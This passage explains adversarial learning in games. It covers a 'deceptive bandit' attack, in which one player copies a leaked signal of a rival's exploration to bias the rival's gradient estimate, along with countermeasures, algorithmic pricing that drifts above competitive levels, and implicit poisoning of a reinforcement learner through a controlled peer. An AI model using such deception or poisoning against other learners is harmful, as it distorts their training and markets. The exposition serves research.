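In the earlier coin-toss experiment, firm 1 produces $x_1 + rs_1$, where $s_1 = \pm1$ is the result of the toss, and estimates the slope of its profit $u_1$ as $s_1u_1/r$. This is called a one-point gradient estimate because it uses a single payoff per round. If an action consists of n numbers, the player draws a random unit vector μ, moves by rμ, and estimates the gradient as the payoff times nμ/r.

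Such estimates are informative only when averaged over many rounds. Suppose both firms plan to produce 1/3, the equilibrium output, and r is 0.03. The true slope is zero, but firm 1's estimate is about 3.7 after an increase and −3.7 after a decrease. The average generally has an error of order r, because it measures the slope of a slightly smoothed payoff function. In this market the error is zero because profits are quadratic.

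Firm 2 also experiments, and its coin affects the price and therefore firm 1's profit. This does no harm if the two coins are independent, because firm 2 is then as likely to expand when firm 1 expands as when firm 1 cuts back. But suppose firm 2 learns the result of firm 1's toss before it produces anything, and adds half of firm 1's change to its own output. These are firm 1's profits, averaged over firm 2's own coin:

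| | Firm 1 produces 0.03 more | Firm 1 produces 0.03 less | Average slope estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 2 experiments independently | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0 |
| Firm 2 copies half of firm 1's change | 0.105 | 0.115 | −0.167 |

Whenever firm 1 tries a higher output, firm 2 also produces more, so the price falls further than it would from firm 1's increase alone. Expansion looks unprofitable, so firm 1 cuts its output.

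### Why smaller experiments don't help

The deceiver doesn't need to see the coin perfectly. In the paper's model it receives a signal

$$\theta = \Lambda\mu_1 + w,$$

where $\mu_1$ is the victim's random direction, Λ distorts it and w is noise. Λ and w may depend on past rounds but not on the directions the players draw in the current one, and Λ has the same average Γ in every round. The deceiver draws its own direction $\mu_2$ and plays $x_2 + r(\mu_2 + c\theta)$, where c is the copying gain. For small r, the victim's payoff is approximately

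$$u_1(x) + r\,\mu_1\cdot\nabla_1u_1 + r\,\mu_2\cdot\nabla_2u_1 + rc\,\theta\cdot\nabla_2u_1.$$

Here $\nabla_1u_1$ is the slope of the victim's payoff in its own action, and $\nabla_2u_1$ is the slope in the deceiver's action. The victim multiplies this payoff by $n\mu_1/r$. On average:

- the first term gives zero, because $\mu_1$ is as likely to point one way as the other;
- the second gives $\nabla_1u_1$, the slope the victim wants;
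- the third gives zero, because the two players draw their directions independently;
- the fourth gives $c\,\Gamma^\top\nabla_2u_1$.

The deceiver's copied move is proportional to r, but the victim divides by r, so the bias stays the same size however small the experiments are. The noise w doesn't affect the bias, even if its mean isn't zero, because it is independent of $\mu_1$. If the deceiver receives the signal only 75% of the time, Γ is 25% smaller, but the deceiver can compensate by raising c by a third.

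In bandit terms, the deceiver is a strong adversary because it acts after learning something about the victim's draw. Its effect is similar to that of the attack on MAMD, which shifted firm 1's reported profit by 0.2r against the direction of each experiment. When the copying gain is 1, firm 1 plans to produce 0.2, and r is small, firm 2's real changes in output shift firm 1's real profit by about the same amount.

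### The shifted equilibrium in the two-firm market

Firm 1's profit falls by $x_1$ for each unit that firm 2 adds, so $\nabla_2u_1 = -x_1$. With a perfect signal, firm 1's average slope estimate is the true slope minus $cx_1$. Firm 2's own estimate remains correct, because it multiplies its profit only by its own coin. The firms therefore settle where

$$1 - (2+c)x_1 - x_2 = 0, \qquad 1 - x_1 - 2x_2 = 0.$$

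The solution is $x_1 = 1/(3+2c)$ and $x_2 = (1+c)/(3+2c)$:

| Copying gain c | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |

With c = 0.5, firm 2's profit rises from 0.111 to 0.141. Firm 1 produces 0.25, but its best response to firm 2's output of 0.375 is 0.3125, so it loses about 0.004 in profit every round. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to T, although nobody has corrupted its feedback. With c = 1, firm 1 produces 0.2 and firm 2 produces 0.4, the same outputs as when an attacker's false profit figures lowered firm 1's apparent best output by 0.1 (and so the slope of its apparent profit by 0.2).

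With a negative gain, firm 2 cuts back whenever firm 1 expands. Expansion then looks better to firm 1 than it is, so firm 1 overproduces and the deceiver loses profit.

### When the deception works and when it pays

The first of the paper's three theorems concerns convergence. If the altered game is still strongly monotone by a sufficient margin, the players approach the new equilibrium, called the deceptive Nash equilibrium. After k rounds, their mean squared distance from it is at most of order

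$$\frac{1}{r^2k} + r^2.$$

Choosing r proportional to $k^{-1/4}$ makes both terms of order $1/\sqrt k$, the usual rate without deception, though the constants get worse as c grows. In the two-firm market with a perfect signal, the theorem covers copying gains below 1. This limit is stricter than necessary here, because the altered market is strongly monotone for every positive gain.

By the second theorem, deception doesn't change where play settles if $\Gamma^\top\nabla_2u_1$ is zero at the honest equilibrium. If this product isn't zero, and the honest equilibrium isn't at the edge of the permitted actions, even a small gain shifts the equilibrium. The product is zero if the signal is uncorrelated with the victim's experiment, or if the deceiver's action doesn't affect the victim's payoff at that point. When actions have several parts, it can also be zero if the deceiver copies only into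 parts that don't matter to the victim.

For example, suppose a subsidy paid firm 1 an amount equal to a third of firm 2's output. The subsidy wouldn't depend on firm 1's output, so it wouldn't change firm 1's best response or the honest equilibrium. But $\nabla_2u_1$ would become $1/3 - x_1$, which is zero at the equilibrium, so copying would no longer move it. According to the paper, this kind of immunity is an unreliable defence because it depends on where the equilibrium is. Removing the correlation works in any game.

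The third theorem gives conditions under which deception raises the deceiver's payoff. At an honest equilibrium inside the permitted range, a small change in the deceiver's own action has almost no effect on its payoff, so any benefit has to come from changing the victim's action. If each action is a single number, a small copying gain of the right sign raises the deceiver's payoff whenever the signal is correlated with the experiment and each player's action affects the other's payoff. If actions are more complicated, the victim's action also has to shift in a direction that affects the deceiver's payoff.

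### The simulation and three countermeasures

*The Deceptive Bandit Problem* tests the attack in a game where two players divide their demand between two shared resources. Each resource works like the two-firm market with different numbers, plus a small penalty for exceeding a reference level. The deceiver receives a noisy signal in 75% of rounds and copies it with a gain of 0.8.

On average over 300 runs, play converged to a neighbourhood of the deceptive equilibrium. The deceiver's cost is −8.11 at the honest equilibrium and about 1.15 lower at the deceptive one. (A negative cost is a benefit.) The paper's cost formula implies that the victim's cost rises from −4.44 to about −3.68.

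The paper then tries three countermeasures, each of which breaks the link between the signal and the victim's current experiment:

1. **Delay.** The deceiver gets the signal one round late. The victim draws a new direction every round, so the old one is useless.
2. **Random sign.** After the leak, the victim privately tosses a coin and reverses its direction on heads. The deceiver's copied move is then as likely to oppose the experiment as to match it.
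3. **Redrawing.** After the leak, the victim discards its direction and draws another.

With each of these, the players converged to the neighbourhood of the honest equilibrium.

The deceiver in these tests doesn't adapt, and the paper leaves a deeper study of defences to future work. The random sign and the redraw work only if the leak comes before the victim's final choice. But the paper's model also allows the signal to measure the action the victim actually takes. A seller whose software can react within seconds might get such a signal by reading the victim's posted price. Reversing or redrawing the experiment wouldn't help against that seller, because the posted price already reflects the final choice. The victim would have to stop the seller from reacting in the same round.

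The evidence is otherwise limited to theory and one stylised game that fits the theory's assumptions. The paper doesn't show that anyone has obtained such a signal from a working system.

### Earlier work on deceptive exploration

*Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of deception for players who adjust their actions continuously. Each player varies its action along a sine wave with its own frequency and multiplies its payoff by the same wave. The effects of the other players' waves average out because their frequencies differ. A player who discovers the victim's frequency can add a small wave at that frequency to its own action.

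Their main example is a market where two firms set prices and share 100 sales. Firm 2 wants a profit of 1,000 and adjusts its copying gain until it gets there, without needing a formula for either firm's profit. Because firm 2's price rises whenever firm 1 tries a higher one, firm 1 loses fewer customers than it otherwise would, and concludes that high prices are safe. These are the outcomes for two profit goals, calculated from the model's formulas:

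| Firm 2's goal | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 43.3 | 36.7 | 889 | 222 |
| 500 | 50 | 40 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 58.3 | 44.1 | 828 | 1,000 |

With the lower goal the victim gains too, because both prices rise. Customers pay the higher prices, and in the model they buy the same total amount at any price. Tang and colleagues conclude that the deceiver can reach any profit it wants, but for profits above 2,000 the formulas give negative sales for firm 1. In another example both firms deceive each other, and both earn more than they would without deception.

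A delay is a weaker defence here, because a sine wave is predictable. If the deceiver's copy is out of step with the victim's wave by an angle φ, the effect is multiplied by cos φ, so a delay of a tenth of a cycle still leaves about 81% of it.

*Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025) extended the analysis to markets with any number of firms, where the victim misjudges how appealing its rivals' products are. *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic Payoffs* (2025), by the same researchers, replaced the sine waves with random perturbations, which requires the deceiver to measure the victim's perturbation exactly and in real time. In *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, the deceiver needs only a signal correlated with that perturbation, and the paper gives a convergence rate for players who move in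 rounds.

### Correlated experiments without a deceiver

The same bias can arise without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose both firms in the quantity market use the same software, and it tosses one coin for both. Each firm's slope estimate is then too low by an amount equal to its own output, so the firms settle where $1 - 3x_1 - x_2 = 0$ and $1 - x_1 - 3x_2 = 0$. Without any agreement, both produce 1/4, the output that maximises their combined profit.

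Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, analyse sellers who repeatedly test small price changes and fit a straight line to the resulting sales. If a seller can't see its rivals' prices and their tests are correlated with its own, it attributes some of the effect of their price changes to its own price, an error called omitted-variable bias. Each seller then behaves as if its rivals would follow its price changes. When sellers see only their own prices and sales, positively correlated tests lead to prices above the Nash equilibrium in markets where a higher price from one seller encourages the others to raise theirs. Prices return to the Nash equilibrium if the tests are independent or if every seller sees all the prices.

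Light and Wang give several reasons why sellers' price tests might coincide. Platforms limit how often sellers can update prices, which encourages them to update in batches at the same times. Shared repricing software may reset many sellers' prices at night, and shopping holidays lead many sellers to cut prices together. Seeing only some rivals' prices may not make a seller better off. If small sellers can see one major seller's prices but not each other's, positively correlated tests can even push prices below the Nash equilibrium.

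Independent experiments at the start are not enough to prevent bias if the firms then stop experimenting. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies firms that set random, independent prices for a while. Each firm then repeatedly fits a demand curve to its own prices and sales and charges the price that looks most profitable. If all the firms start below the Nash price, their estimates lead them to raise prices at about the same time. Each firm's sales are higher than if it had raised its price alone, so it underestimates how sensitive its customers are to price and raises its price again.

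Baek and colleagues prove that prices end above the Nash level if the firms' average starting prices are similar and either all above or all below that level. With two firms, this condition holds for at least a quarter of the possible pairs of starting averages. If all firms start around the same average price, anywhere below the Nash price, with very little variation, they reach the monopoly price if they continue for long enough. High prices also appeared in simulations based on rental housing in Greater Boston. In Light and Wang's model, independent tests prevent this because firms never stop running them.

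### Training against a peer whose behaviour will change

In the two-firm market, firm 1 fails to find its best response to firm 2's actual behaviour. A learner can also respond perfectly to another agent's behaviour during training and still learn the wrong strategy, if the other agent behaves differently later. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who exploits this by controlling the learner's peer during training. The attacker tries to make the learner adopt a target policy while changing the peer's usual behaviour as little as possible.

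In their small example, the peer chooses a or b. The learner earns 1 if it makes the same choice, 0 if it makes the other, and a fixed reward ρ if it does nothing. The peer normally always chooses a, so the learner should too. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the attacker wants doing nothing to earn the learner at least 0.1 more on average than either choice. The attacker can make the peer choose a only 70% of the time during training. Choosing a then earns the learner 0.7 on average, so it learns to do nothing. Once the peer goes back to always choosing a, the learner keeps earning 0.8 when it could earn 1.

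This attacker is less powerful than one who can falsify rewards. If ρ were 0.4, the attack would be impossible, because whichever option the peer chose more often would earn the learner at least 0.5. An attacker who could change rewards without limit could still succeed by raising ρ above 1. In larger problems with many states, Mohammadi and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a suitable peer policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Their search methods still found low-cost attacks in several test environments.
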